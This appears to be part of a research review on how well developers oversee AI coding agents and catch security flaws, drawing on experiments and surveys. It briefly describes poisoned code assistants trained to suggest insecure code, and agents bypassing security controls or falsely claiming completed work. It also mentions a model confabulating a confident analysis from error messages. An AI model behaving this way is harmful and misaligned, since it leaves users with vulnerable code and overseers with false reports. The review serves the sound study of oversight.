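White and colleagues think the students were doing two jobs at once, reading the code and deciding how far to believe the chatbot. If reviewers of an agent's work do the same, the monitoring account can explain their misses without an outside task, because deciding how far to believe the agent already competes for their attention. But the students were novices asking questions about code, which is not quite the same as reviewing a finished change, and the experiment didn't measure whether they overlooked errors.

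In a larger experiment, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python tasks, either without AI or with one of three ways of using the same model. AI help reduced their workload, saved time and led to more correct code. The researchers also built an index of the burden of verification from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between activities. This index partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from task to task. It counts pauses as a burden, but in *Looks Fine to Me* people who paused more caught more defects, so pauses may well be both tiring and useful.

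These results fit what practitioners report. Most developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described reading AI output line by line, because they were accountable for it, and having to "work harder" than before. A reviewer who gives the first change full attention may therefore have less attention left for later ones.

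### What attentive developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the result, and one read and approved every line.

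The interviews also show that someone can pay close attention to code without understanding it well. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". But someone new to a language knows little about its typical mistakes, and might miss a flaw that an experienced Go programmer would spot in seconds.

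Others saved effort by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or by assuming that an agent had followed the plan they had agreed with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because there is too much code to read. The developers also had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. A developer who suspects a minor problem therefore knows that raising it will mean rereading everything.

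Users expect serious failures to be hard to spot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control or claiming to have done something it had not. Users tended to rate the more severe kinds as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. This could be a selection effect, because people can't report experiencing a failure they never noticed.

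### Flaws that are rarely there

People also miss things simply because those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed about 30 percent. They had no automation to rely on and no other task. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and want stronger evidence before saying that something is there.

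Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests they had got used to pressing "no" and noticed their mistake a moment too late. A reviewer who notices such a mistake can usually reopen the change. But Wolfe's group later found that people searching simulated baggage X-rays, a harder task, still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Finding a flaw in code is probably more like the harder task.

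The effect matters for interpreting the experiments on code because flaws were common in them. The agent in *Looks Fine to Me* got two-thirds of the functions wrong at first, and half the assertions Kaufman and colleagues used were incorrect. A developer whose agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of 20 encounters flaws far less often, and may miss a larger share of them than these participants did.

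A reviewer's objections are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose the programmers in that study had judged 100 assertions, 5 of them wrong, with the same accuracy. They would have rejected two or three of the wrong ones and about 25 of the correct ones, so roughly ten out of eleven objections would have been mistaken. A reviewer who keeps raising false alarms will probably learn to raise fewer, and will then miss more real flaws.

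A reviewer should miss flaws just as often in a careful colleague's code if the flaws are equally rare, so the effect of rarity isn't specific to automation. Researchers could therefore mistake this effect for complacency if they compare a very reliable agent with a less reliable one without accounting for how many flaws each group had the chance to find.

### Several agents at once

Many developers now start a second agent, and perhaps a third, on other tasks before the first has finished. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for supervising such sessions, based on a study of 14 developers who regularly work this way. They said it was a burden to coordinate and monitor the agents, switch between tasks, and work out where each session stood after an interruption. According to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, the programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than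 four or five hours a day because keeping up with them is such a strain.

Supervising several agents looks much like handling the competing tasks in the 1993 experiment, except that the developer can put off reviewing finished code. In principle, a developer with five agents can therefore review each change as carefully as a developer with one.

In practice, the queue of changes to review grows as a developer runs more agents. If each agent delivers a change every 12 minutes, a developer with one agent has 12 minutes per review, slightly more than the 10.8 minutes that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent on average when they fixed a silent defect. With two agents the developer has 6 minutes, about as long as participants spent when they missed a defect, and with four agents only 3. The comparison is rough, because participants' times included writing the function with the agent and making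 repairs, and because spending longer may not have been what led them to the defect. But a developer who wants to keep every agent busy has to shorten the reviews, and then the monitoring account applies again, even if each review is a single task.

The developers in these accounts described their workload, but nobody counted the flaws they missed, so we can only guess how much worse the reviews become. Running more agents should worsen reviews most among people who would otherwise have recognised the flaw.

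### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the proposed causes independently while keeping the flawed code the same. They could have developers review a series of sound changes and then one with a latent error. Half would believe that one agent wrote all the changes, and the other half that a different colleague they didn't know wrote each one. The second group would stand in for manual control, because it would have no single author's record to rely on. If the second group caught the error more often, the agent's run of successes would have made the first group complacent in roughly the sense that psychologists measure.

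Half of each group would also have to answer questions from a second agent while they reviewed. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could leave early by checking less. Afterwards, the researchers would show those who had missed the error an input that exposes it and the code's output for that input, and ask whether the output was right.

If the monitoring account is right, most misses would come from the developers who also had the second agent to deal with. If those without one missed the error about as often, the answers to the last question would show why. Developers who saw at once on that question that the result was wrong had the knowledge but hadn't thought of the test, as with most of the misses in *Looks Fine to Me*. Developers who still saw nothing wrong could not have caught the error however long they looked. Adding a group who could leave whenever they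 liked would show how many misses come from choosing to save time.

Such a study would take a lot of developers' time. Detecting a difference between catching 40 and 60 percent of errors with the usual statistical power would require nearly 100 developers in each group, if each reviews one flawed change. If only one change in 20 is flawed and each review takes ten minutes, every developer has to work for more than three hours to produce a single catch or miss. Researchers who plant a defect in every third task get their data much faster, but participants soon learn to expect defects, as some did in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me*.

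## Whether insecure code written with AI shows reduced checking

Researchers who study code security don't have to plant defects, because programmers and AI assistants both write vulnerable code anyway. They can set a task, give some people an assistant and look for vulnerabilities in the results. Vulnerabilities are also the clearest examples of latent errors, since the code works until somebody attacks it. If people with an assistant hand in more vulnerable code, one might suspect that they checked less.

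Three other explanations would produce the same result. The assistant may suggest flawed code that the person would not have written alone. The person may not know enough about security to recognise the flaw. Or nobody may have asked for security, so the person and the assistant both worked only on making the program run. Let *p* be the chance that the first draft contains a flaw, whoever wrote it, and *d* the chance that the person finds and repairs the flaw before handing the code in:

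share of insecure submissions = *p* × (1 − *d*)

A submission can be insecure because the AI suggested flawed code, because the person checked it less, or because they didn't know enough to spot the flaw. If nobody asks for security, the draft is more likely to be flawed because it leaves security out, and the person is less likely to notice because they aren't looking for it. Most experiments measure only the share of insecure submissions, so they can't show which of these happened.

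### Whether an assistant makes code less secure

The best-known experiment dates from 2022 and is reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 47 people a series of short programming tasks and up to two hours to do them. Thirty-three could query an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, and 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and only 15 percent were professionals. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and scored the other five by hand.

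| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI | Insecure with AI | Insecure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partly secure, unfinished or impossible to judge. People with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks, and the researchers called the C task inconclusive.

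The folder task is almost the same as the download function. The assistant often wrote code that checked whether a path began with `/safedir` without first working out where the path led, so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` would pass the check. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then asked for the folder restriction, and accepted a version with this flaw. Most people who solved the task securely already knew about the problem or found it through a web search. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less. If so, the assistant also changed where people got their information. Current models may make this mistake less often, since Vanta found no path traversal in its 2026 test of recent Claude models.

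The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's summary implies. After the researchers adjusted for programming experience, student status and security courses, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all the tasks. But chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 5.6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent limit. In the same analysis, the difference on each individual task also missed the stricter limit the researchers set to account for making several comparisons.

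Two of the simpler comparisons are also shaky. According to the paper's text, 7 percent of the people without the assistant wrote database code that an attacker could exploit, which would make the difference from the 36 percent with the assistant statistically significant. But the paper's table gives 21 percent, which fits its other figures, and chance could easily produce that smaller gap. In the signing task, only four people in total wrote a secure answer. The researchers reported a 3.9 percent probability of a difference this large arising by chance, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test they used, gives about 7 percent.

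Other early experiments showed less harm or none. For *Lost at C* (2022), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, some with help from a smaller OpenAI model. The assistant led to more working code and at most 10 percent more critical security bugs, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Owura Asare and colleagues reported in 2024 on 25 students and professionals who did two C tasks with or without GitHub Copilot. People with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task, processing a transaction, and about equally secure code on the easier one, a sign-in, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026).

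Perry and colleagues point out that their C task was also the one that showed no harm. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of programming language. Chance may also play a part, because each experiment had few participants.

### What "no significant difference" can rule out

In a much larger experiment, Jost and colleagues recruited freelance developers to build part of a Python web application where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. All three groups were told to pay attention to security. After excluding people who had used the wrong tool, the researchers had 53 in each group, 159 in all.

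Participants scored one point for avoiding each of five kinds of vulnerability. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. The result in the paper's title is therefore null, though average scores were higher with AI.

The researchers chose the number of participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a "medium" effect, meaning one where the spread of the group averages is a quarter of the spread of scores within a group. Scores within the groups had a spread of about one point, so if the three group averages were evenly spaced, a medium effect would be a gap of about 0.6 points between the best group and the worst.

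The researchers scored only the 138 people who handed in working code, which reduced the chance of detecting a medium effect to about 74 percent, somewhat lower than planned. The observed effect was smaller, at about 0.18, and an experiment of this size would detect a true effect that small less than half of the time. It could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The range of differences that fit the data is more informative than the test. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads, the true average with free Gemini could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 points below the average without AI to 0.67 points above it. For paid Gemini the range runs from no difference to about 0.9 points above. The experiment therefore gives good reason to reject a large harm, such as a loss of half a point, but a small harm from the free version remains possible, and so does a fairly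 large benefit from either. (Dropping the code that didn't work may also have made the groups less comparable. That removed 12 people with free Gemini, 6 without AI and 3 with paid Gemini.)

Even a precise finding of no difference would not show that people checked as much as before. Suppose people working alone write a flawed first draft 60 percent of the time and repair 40 percent of the flaws, so they hand in insecure code 36 percent of the time. If the assistant's drafts are flawed only 40 percent of the time but people repair just 10 percent of the flaws, they still hand in insecure code 36 percent of the time, because the better drafts offset the much lower rate of repair.

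The assistant's contribution varied by vulnerability. Without AI, 40 percent of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 percent of those with Gemini. But nearly everyone in all three groups left the application open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Only four participants mentioned taking any measure against it. Gemini may have supplied better code for storing passwords, or it may have reminded people that passwords need protection. The researchers saw only the finished code, so they could not tell which.

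Programming experience made a clearer difference. According to the paper's table, about five more years of it raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 23 percent, though one passage in the text gives 43 percent and another 23. Some experienced developers said they used what they knew to verify Gemini's suggestions. That fits the knowledge explanation, although experienced people may also write better first drafts. Self-reported security experience didn't help. Developers who had it averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

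### Security that nobody requested

Developers neglected security before AI assistants existed. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked students to build the part of a website that stores users' passwords. None of the students who received no instruction about security thought the task required a secure solution.

The usual way to protect passwords is to add a random value, called a salt, to each one and store a hash of the result, a scrambled value from which it is hard to recover the original. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 freelance developers did a similar task in 2024. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group was told to store the passwords securely, one was told to use an AI tool, one was given both instructions, and one was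 given neither. The researchers scored the code from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | First version stored readable passwords | Average score of first version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

A one-sentence instruction about security reduced the number of developers who stored readable passwords from 32 of 40 to 9 of 40. This result separates the explanations more clearly than any other in this literature, because the instruction was the only planned difference between the two groups.

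The researchers then asked everyone who had stored readable passwords to make the storage secure. In the group with no instructions, all 15 of these developers submitted a new version, and 12 scored at least 5 out of 7, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the first versions. Complacency about AI can't explain most of them either, since 10 of the 15 used no AI.

It is less clear whether the instruction to use AI did harm. Groups told to use AI averaged lower in both comparisons, by 1.0 and 0.7 points. Neither difference was significant, but with only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate harm.

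The researchers emphasise that, among developers who received both instructions, those who used an assistant scored higher than those who didn't. But the developers chose whether to follow the AI instruction, and six of the seven who didn't follow it also stored readable passwords at first. Those seven may simply pay less attention to instructions.

Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students do the task in 2023 and recorded their screens. One student, who had been told to use AI but given no instruction about security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT's answer recommended bcrypt, a standard way of hashing them. The student adopted every suggestion except that one, and said in the interview that they had not been aware of security. Because ChatGPT had recommended the protection, this was not a failure to catch a flawed suggestion.

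Even people who know that security matters often leave it out of their prompts. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 professional developers that their code would be evaluated for security. Only two deliberately raised the subject with Copilot, and another five copied a phrase about security from the task description. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, about 1 percent of prompts mentioned security or safety.

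Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw the same thing among working engineers. They interviewed 15 about security and then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, an agent that works from the command line, on a task with no stated security requirement. None of the 14 mentioned security in the first prompt, even though they had just spent part of the session discussing it. (Another passage in the paper says 12 of 14.)

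Only two of the engineers noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the agent's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned a kind of attack the engineer hadn't thought of.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers using AI think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. The engineers' accounts support this, but the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the same people would have thought of security earlier if they had written the code themselves. The results from the 2017 students suggest that many would not have. One engineer also said he was satisfied with the result for research purposes but would not have been at work.

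### Flaws that people did not recognise

Asking for secure code helps only if the person or the assistant knows how to write it. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, each developer did one task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other used OAuth, which lets an application read someone's Gmail without learning the password. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot.

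For the encrypted connection, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it used an outdated protocol or failed to specify one. None of the 44 had the program check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could impersonate that server. Because everyone in both groups omitted this check, the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes the omission more common, but it does show that developers make it without an AI to rely on.

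The developers had two hours for both tasks, which was ample time. With Copilot, they needed an average of 14 minutes for the encrypted connection and 23 for the Gmail task. Copilot also helped them write programs that worked. Twenty of the 22 developers who used it finished a working Gmail program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it.

Most also thought their code was secure. According to the paper, 31 of 44 thought so about the code they wrote with Copilot, and the same number thought so about the code they wrote without it. Perry and colleagues had found that people with an assistant were more confident on every task, but parts of that comparison rest on very few people. For example, among those who got the encryption task wrong, people with the assistant rated their security at 3.5 out of 5 on average and people without it at 2.0, but the second group had only two people. People may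 be overconfident about security whether or not they have AI.

After the experiment, Mousavi and colleagues took the saved conversations with Copilot and added a message asking it to review the code and improve its security. Copilot corrected the protocol in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server check in 42 percent. Developers could therefore have removed many of these flaws without understanding them, by asking for a security review. For the Gmail task, however, Copilot did not add or recommend several standard protections even after this message, so developers would have had to know about them already.

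Some developers accept insecure code even after a warning. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of four conditions, a ChatGPT-like assistant recommended MD5, an old hash function unsuitable for passwords. Of the developers warned about insecure recommendations, 32 percent still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

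The warning had given these developers a reason to be suspicious, so inattention is a poor explanation for what they did. They seem to have assessed the code and reached the wrong conclusion. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, some of the developers who declined to revise their readable passwords made a similar mistake, believing that Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse, protected the passwords.

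### How much depends on the suggestion

Naiakshina and colleagues decided in advance what the assistant would recommend. This removed one of the main uncertainties in the comparison by Perry and colleagues, where each person received different code. Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, also controlled the source of the flaws. They studied "poisoned" assistants, whose training data an attacker had tampered with so that the model would suggest insecure code. Jost and colleagues report that the laboratory part of this study involved 30 professional developers, and that those with a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code.

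These experiments show that flawed suggestions can reach the finished program even when the developer is a professional. They don't show that people checked the assistant's code less than they would have checked their own. A developer who would miss MD5 in a colleague's code will also miss it in the assistant's, and the assistant can increase the number of insecure programs by suggesting MD5 more often than the developer would have chosen it.

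Perry and colleagues tried to trace each mistake to its source by watching the recordings. For every type of mistake, the assistant contributed to at least as many cases as the participant did. This points towards flawed suggestions, but the researchers acknowledge that attributing mistakes depends partly on judgement. When someone pastes in bad code without reading it properly, the suggestion and the missing check both contribute to the mistake.

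One student in the laboratory group studied by Yardim and colleagues didn't know what a salt was, but scored 6 out of 7 by copying a good solution from ChatGPT. Another lost half a point by altering ChatGPT's code. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to a third student, who couldn't get the library to work and asked for a method that didn't need one. ChatGPT then supplied a weaker hash with no salt, and the student scored 2.

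The security of finished code is a poor measure of how much someone checked it, especially when the assistant's suggestions vary from one request to the next. A researcher who saw only the code might take the first of these students for a careful reviewer and the third for a careless one, even though the third had received secure code and abandoned it because of a technical obstacle.

### What researchers recorded about checking

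The laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues comes closest to measuring checking directly. The researchers analysed screen recordings in ten-second intervals, noting when the students copied code and whether they assessed it first. Eleven of the 21 students said it was important to check an assistant's answers. Only two checked every piece of code before adopting it. Most copied at least some code without assessing it, and one assessed nothing.

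This is good evidence that people check less than they say they should, but it doesn't yet show that AI made them check less. The students in the 2017 study also copied code, mostly from blog posts, and nobody measured how carefully they read it. Measuring complacency requires comparing how much people check with and without an automated system to rely on, and the recordings only show how much they check with one.

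Perry and colleagues also recorded participants' screens and counted how often they copied the assistant's output. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25 percent of outputs, compared with 7 percent for those with experience. On the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often. Of the secure answers, 87 percent differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People who edited more may have been checking more, but they may also have been better programmers with their own ideas.

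In that study, the assistant gave one participant message-signing code that needed an extra library to run. The participant installed the library, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The library was insecure, but testing whether the signatures worked would not reveal that. An observer counting tests would have recorded this participant as diligent, so it matters what kind of checking researchers count.

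The studies differ in what they can separate:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What it can tell apart | What they recorded about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Access to an assistant | Little; the traced mistakes point towards flawed suggestions | Copying, edits and screen recordings |
| *Lost at C* | Access to an assistant | Only the overall effect | No known measure |
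| Asare and colleagues | Access to an assistant | Only the overall effect, on an easy and a hard task | No known measure |
| Jost and colleagues | No AI, free Gemini or paid Gemini | Largely removes the missing request, since everyone had an instruction about security; the effect of experience fits a lack of knowledge | Only what developers said afterwards |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot on one of two tasks | Flaws that a request would have fixed from flaws that needed knowledge | Prompts |
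| Yardim and colleagues | Instructions about security and AI | A missing request from the other three explanations | Screen recordings, for the students only |
| Bappy and colleagues | Nothing; everyone used the same agent | Knowing about security from asking for it | Observation of prompts and reviews |
| Naiakshina and colleagues | Prompts, warnings and guidelines about security | A lack of suspicion from a mistaken judgement | Whether people accepted the weak code |
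| Oh and colleagues | The kind of tool, with poisoned suggestions | Flawed suggestions from the person's own mistakes | Whether insecure code reached the result |

None of these studies varied only the assistant's reliability. The comparison of free and paid Gemini comes closest. Of the people using the paid version, 50 of 53 produced working code, compared with 41 of 53 using the free version, so the paid version may have been more reliable. If reliability leads to complacency, people using the paid version should have trusted it more and checked it less.

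Users of the paid version reported no more trust in it than users of the free one (averages of 4.76 and 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 7), and their code was no less secure. But the paid version may have both made better suggestions and encouraged less checking, and these effects would offset each other. Without a record of what people checked, the comparison can't show whether they checked less.

### A design that would isolate complacency

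Shakya, Wijesiriwardana and colleagues (2026) apply the complacency hypothesis to security in *Secure Coding Drift in LLM-Assisted Post-Quantum Cryptography Development*. They describe a developer who at first checks an assistant's cryptographic code carefully, then accepts more and more of it unread as the code keeps passing its tests. The paper proposes a training system with points and challenges to counter this decline in checking, but it offers no data showing that the decline occurs.

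To test the idea, researchers would need to control the assistant's output. Participants could believe they were working with an ordinary coding agent while a script returned code the researchers had written in advance. Everyone would do 15 small tasks and then receive the same 16th piece of code, a download function with the path traversal flaw. Because everyone would receive the same flaw, differences in the quality of the assistant's code could not explain who missed it.

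Every task description would say that the code must withstand attack, and the script would return the same code whatever the participant typed. A failure to ask for secure code therefore could not explain any difference between groups. Participants would still differ in their interest in security, but random assignment would spread the interested people across the groups.

The groups would differ only in whether they were shown the agent's earlier errors. In each group, 3 of the first 15 pieces of code would be wrong. In the first group, all three would fail visibly at hand-over, and participants would get a message naming the fault and a corrected version, so that they gained no extra practice in finding bugs. In the second group, the three faulty pieces would pass their tests without comment. The agent would be 80 percent reliable in both groups. It would also appear 80 percent reliable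 to the first group, but 100 percent reliable to the second unless participants found the hidden errors themselves.

A third group would receive the download function as its first task with the agent. These developers would not have seen the agent succeed or fail, so their behavior would show how much developers check code from an unfamiliar source. The researchers could give them 15 programming tasks without AI beforehand, so that they would be about as tired as the others.

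The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a check, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did for the simulated space station. For the download function, the checks might include reading the line that builds the path, working out where a path containing `../` leads and requesting a file outside the folder. The computer could record which lines each person displayed, what they looked up and which inputs they tried. Counting these actions would measure checking even for people who never found the flaw.

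Afterwards, all participants would see a short piece of unrelated code with the same weakness and be asked directly whether an outsider could use it to read other files. This would show which participants could recognise the flaw. The question would have to come last, because asking it earlier would tell them what to look for.

If hidden errors make people complacent, the group that saw no failures would carry out fewer of the listed checks than the group that saw three, and its members who could recognise the flaw would miss it more often. If the two groups checked equally and most misses came from people who failed the final question, lack of knowledge would be the better explanation. If the group that saw failures checked more than the group without a record, while the group that saw none checked about as much as the group without a record, the visible failures would have made people more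 watchful and the run of successes would have had little effect.

Counting checks would also require fewer developers than comparing how many caught the flaw. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the number of checks with the usual 80 percent power, the researchers would need about 64 developers in each group. At ten minutes per task, each developer would work for over two and a half hours. To test for a gradual decline of the kind Shakya and colleagues describe, the researchers would have to spread the tasks over several weeks and include code with the flaw more than once, without letting any developer learn from the earlier occasions that it was there.

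## Whether flaws found later correct the habit of light checking

Some latent errors are eventually found. The developer who accepted the download function may hear, months later, that a stranger has downloaded the server's list of user accounts. If such news makes people check more carefully, light checking will correct itself, although late. For that to happen, someone has to find the flaw, the news has to reach the person who accepted the work, and that person has to check more closely and keep doing so. Researchers have collected a fair amount of data on how long flaws last in accepted work, but very little on what people do once they hear about one.

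### How trust recovers after a failure

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray reported an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling its pumps by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers. Trust fell after a pump developed a fault, and it recovered gradually over later runs rather than as soon as the pump worked again. In a second experiment, which they published in 1994, people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand. Bonnie Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it.

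Based on these results, each failure that people notice should lead to a period of closer monitoring, but it is uncertain how long that period lasts. Other studies have found only weak links between trust and monitoring, and in *Looks Fine to Me* a single success may have undone the effect of a visible failure.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People running the plant could adjust their trust because a fault affected the run in front of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had no such feedback. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had reason to trust the system less as soon as it failed, but apparently didn't realise this until the grounding.

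### Immediate, delayed and missing feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people never learn whether advice was right. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. The questions were hard, so people could not easily judge the advice from their own knowledge. In a trial run, students choosing between two options got only 47 percent right.

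When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

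Until a latent error surfaces, the user of an agent is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. The experiment is a less reliable guide to what happens once an error has surfaced. Participants with feedback learned within minutes whether each answer was right, and the bad chatbot had been wrong every time. A developer may hear about one flaw in hundreds of changes and never gets confirmation that the others are sound.

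When a flaw surfaces late, the developer also has to work out what caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often revised decisions that had little to do with the loss or blamed the wrong adviser.

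The score was on the screen throughout the game, so players could see that they were losing but didn't know why. After five months, a developer may have forgotten what they asked the agent to do and how closely they read the result. They could blame the agent, the wording of the request or a colleague without ever thinking of the five-minute check.

People who correctly blame the AI may still not change what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways feedback can fail. A person's stated belief about the AI may stay the same, change too little, or change without affecting how much they rely on it. The paper also suggests that early feedback may anchor later judgments. If so, one late discovery would have to outweigh months in which everything seemed to work.

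None of these experiments involved delegated work. No experiment seems to have measured how closely people check an agent's work after they learn of a flaw in work they accepted from it weeks earlier.

Even a developer who reasons well might hardly react to a flaw found later. Suppose one of 200 accepted changes, none with known flaws, turns out to contain the path traversal. A simple way to estimate a rate from few cases is to add one imaginary flawed change and one imaginary sound change to the record. The estimated flaw rate rises from 1 in 202 to 2 in 202, or from about 0.5 to 1 percent. If a flaw costs $2,000, as in the earlier example, the expected gain from a $30 review rises only from $4 to $8. Learning how large the loss can be may matter more. A developer who now believes that a flaw can cost $10,000 would expect to gain $40 from a $30 review, and so should start reviewing changes.

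### One assistant's silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record of how people discover such flaws, though it covers only one system. It documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing digests and backing up files. Every automatic check reported success during each failure. In one case, a job collected error messages instead of notes, and the language model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

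The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. A person found about 70 percent of them by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests found practically none, partly because Wu chose only silent failures, which left out any that a test had caught.

The 60-day figure could overstate or understate how long failures stay hidden. It refers to a failing backup that Wu, the system's owner, elsewhere calls a 60-day investigation, so Wu seems to have known about the problem for part of that time. But the assistant had been running for only about three months when the last of these cases occurred, so the study could not have recorded a failure that stayed hidden for a year. It also leaves out every failure that nobody had noticed by then. Wu set aside half an hour a week to check the system's output for problems. Few users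 do that, so similar failures would probably last longer elsewhere.

According to Wu's account, after each discovery Wu and Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the system, wrote a report on the causes and added automatic checks. When they reviewed the first 15 cases, they found that the earlier checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the new checks would largely block 13 from recurring. Yet silent failures kept appearing in new forms at a roughly constant rate.

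Finding a flaw may therefore teach people to look for that flaw but do little to help them find others. A developer who has dealt with path traversal may examine every file path and still accept code that sends two customers each other's invoices. Wu did begin to check more generally, by reading the output every week, but Wu wrote 22 detailed reports in eight weeks and is not typical.

### What scanners count

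Much larger data sets count something different. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, that five AI coding tools had made in public projects. They ran scanners, which search code for suspicious patterns, on the files before and after each commit. They could track 464,900 of the issues that the AI's commits introduced, and 105,364 (22.7 percent) were still in the latest version of the project.

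Most of these issues are minor. Of the issues the scanners attributed to the AI's commits, 89.3 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Security issues made up 4.7 percent. The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was about file paths built in a way that might allow path traversal. The download function could well trigger it, but so could code that builds a path from a name no outsider can influence. Such a warning is a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't prove that anyone could attack it.

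| Time since the AI's commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain is about the same for the oldest and the newest. If people kept finding and fixing issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest should remain. Perhaps people fix most issues within weeks and leave the rest alone. The age groups may also differ in other ways, because the tools and the projects that used them changed over the period.

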